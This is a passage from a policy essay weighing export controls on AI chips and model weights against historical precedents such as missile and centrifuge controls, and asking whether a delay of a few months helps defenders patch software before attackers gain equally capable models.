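Earlier controls on weapons technology are associated with delays of years, although their effect is hard to separate from that of other causes. In 1987, the G7 governments agreed to restrict exports of long-range missiles and their parts through the Missile Technology Control Regime. Argentina, Egypt and Iraq had been developing a missile called Condor II with European help, and they never completed it. But North Korea, which was outside the regime, weakened it by copying Soviet Scud missiles and selling its versions to Iran and Syria. A foreign developer's open release can weaken an American control on weights in a similar way.

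Centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, are a closer parallel to training methods. A. Q. Khan left the Netherlands in 1975 with centrifuge designs and the names of suppliers. Pakistan could probably have built a bomb by the mid-1980s, and it tested one in 1998. Khan's network later sold designs and parts to other countries, including Libya, which still had no working enrichment plant when it gave up its programme in 2003. Theft and a black market got around the controls, but the countries that obtained the designs still needed years to make precise parts and learn to run the machines. A rival that stole a training method but lacked chips might face a similar delay, whereas stolen weights would work immediately on hardware the thief may already have.

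The chip controls that the United States began tightening in October 2022 are the only one of these precedents that applies directly to AI. Four years later, Chinese developers were still training competitive models, some of them with smuggled chips or chips rented in other countries. But a source told Reuters that Moonshot, which rents most of its computing power abroad, expects the time between its major releases to grow from the usual six months to 12 or more if it loses that access entirely, because chips available in China couldn't make up the shortfall. If so, the earlier rules restricted Moonshot's supply inside China, but renting abroad let it avoid much of the delay.

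The delay would last only until China made enough good chips of its own, and the controls give Chinese companies a strong reason to make them. Huawei's next AI chip, the Ascend 950DT, is rated at 2,000 trillion low-precision operations a second, according to Tom's Hardware, compared with 50,000 trillion for Nvidia's Rubin R200. Paul Triolo, a consultant quoted by VOA, calls 2027 "a critical year" for finding out whether Chinese hardware can sustain long training runs.

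### Whether a few months are worth it

A short delay can be very valuable if defenders use it. Suppose a software company needs three months with a new model to find and repair the flaws in its software. If attackers get an equally capable model after one month, the company's customers are exposed for two months, but if attackers get it after four months, the flaws will already be repaired. Securing the weights in the earlier example would therefore remove the whole period of exposure, and would do so again for each new generation of models. This is why UK AISI describes the gap as preparation time.

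Attackers can use a model quickly once they have it. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned Firefox security fixes into working attacks on six releases, at a cost of about $1,000 each. The fixes were public but had not yet reached users. A company therefore can't rely on attackers being slow or short of money.

A lead of several months could also let a government slow its own developers. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, argued in September 2026 that democracies could pace their development only as far as their lead over China allowed. On this view, each month that controls add to the lead gives developers another month to make a model safer.

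One argument against the controls is that defenders rarely use the extra time. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that most successful intrusions still exploit basic failings, such as unpatched software and default passwords. An organisation that has ignored those for years is unlikely to fix them in four months. Controls may also exclude the defenders who most need help. In the summer of 2026, for example, a hospital in an allied country had no way to apply for access to Mythos.

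Qian makes a similar objection. She asked people in Washington how far ahead of China the United States would need to be before it could slow down, and nobody had a clear answer. Chinese models had trailed on general benchmarks throughout the previous year, but people kept describing China as about to catch up. If no lead is ever large enough, controls can't make it possible to slow down, and "get ahead first" becomes a permanent argument against regulation.

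The drawbacks of the controls may also last much longer than the delay. Europe kept building Galileo after the United States stopped degrading GPS, and a company that has rebuilt its products around a Chinese model has little reason to switch back when a licence requirement ends. A few months' delay is much easier to justify for a model with a specific dangerous ability, when named defenders, including foreign ones, can start using it on the first day, than for a general lead that nobody plans to use.
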